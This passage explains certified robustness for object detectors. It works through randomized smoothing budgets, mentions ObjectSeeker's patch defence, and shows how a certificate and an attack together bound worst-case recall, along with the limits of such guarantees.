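Certified methods for detectors also work only with "quite tiny" perturbations, according to Li and colleagues. A 300 × 300 colour image has 270,000 values, and changing each by 8 levels out of 255 gives a perturbation of size 16.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Noise with σ = 0.25, or about 64 levels, makes an image very grainy. Yet at r = σ, the guarantee would cover a change of only 0.12 levels per value if the attacker spread it evenly. Stronger noise would extend the guarantee, but the detector would find fewer objects in the noisy copies.

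Other certified methods cover narrower cases. Lébé and colleagues cite work that calculates the worst possible IoU for single-object detectors, and a modified YOLOv2 that detects runways in 128 × 128 pixel images. For patches, Winter and colleagues describe ObjectSeeker, which masks parts of the image without knowing where the patch is and can guarantee some detections. *AdROD* notes that ObjectSeeker is less effective when the patch overlaps the object.

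A certificate and an attack are most useful together. Suppose median smoothing guarantees a recall of at least 30 per cent on a test set, and the strongest known attack leaves recall at 45 per cent. Worst-case recall then lies between 30 and 45 per cent, and a stronger attack or a better proof would narrow this range. If an attack pushed recall below 30 per cent, either the proof or the test would almost certainly contain an error.

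Both numbers must refer to the same images, budget and detector. The guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, so the evaluator has to attack that detector, not the original network. The guarantee also covers only the tested images. Carlini and colleagues point out that such a proof does not guarantee robustness on new images, which a detector encounters in use.
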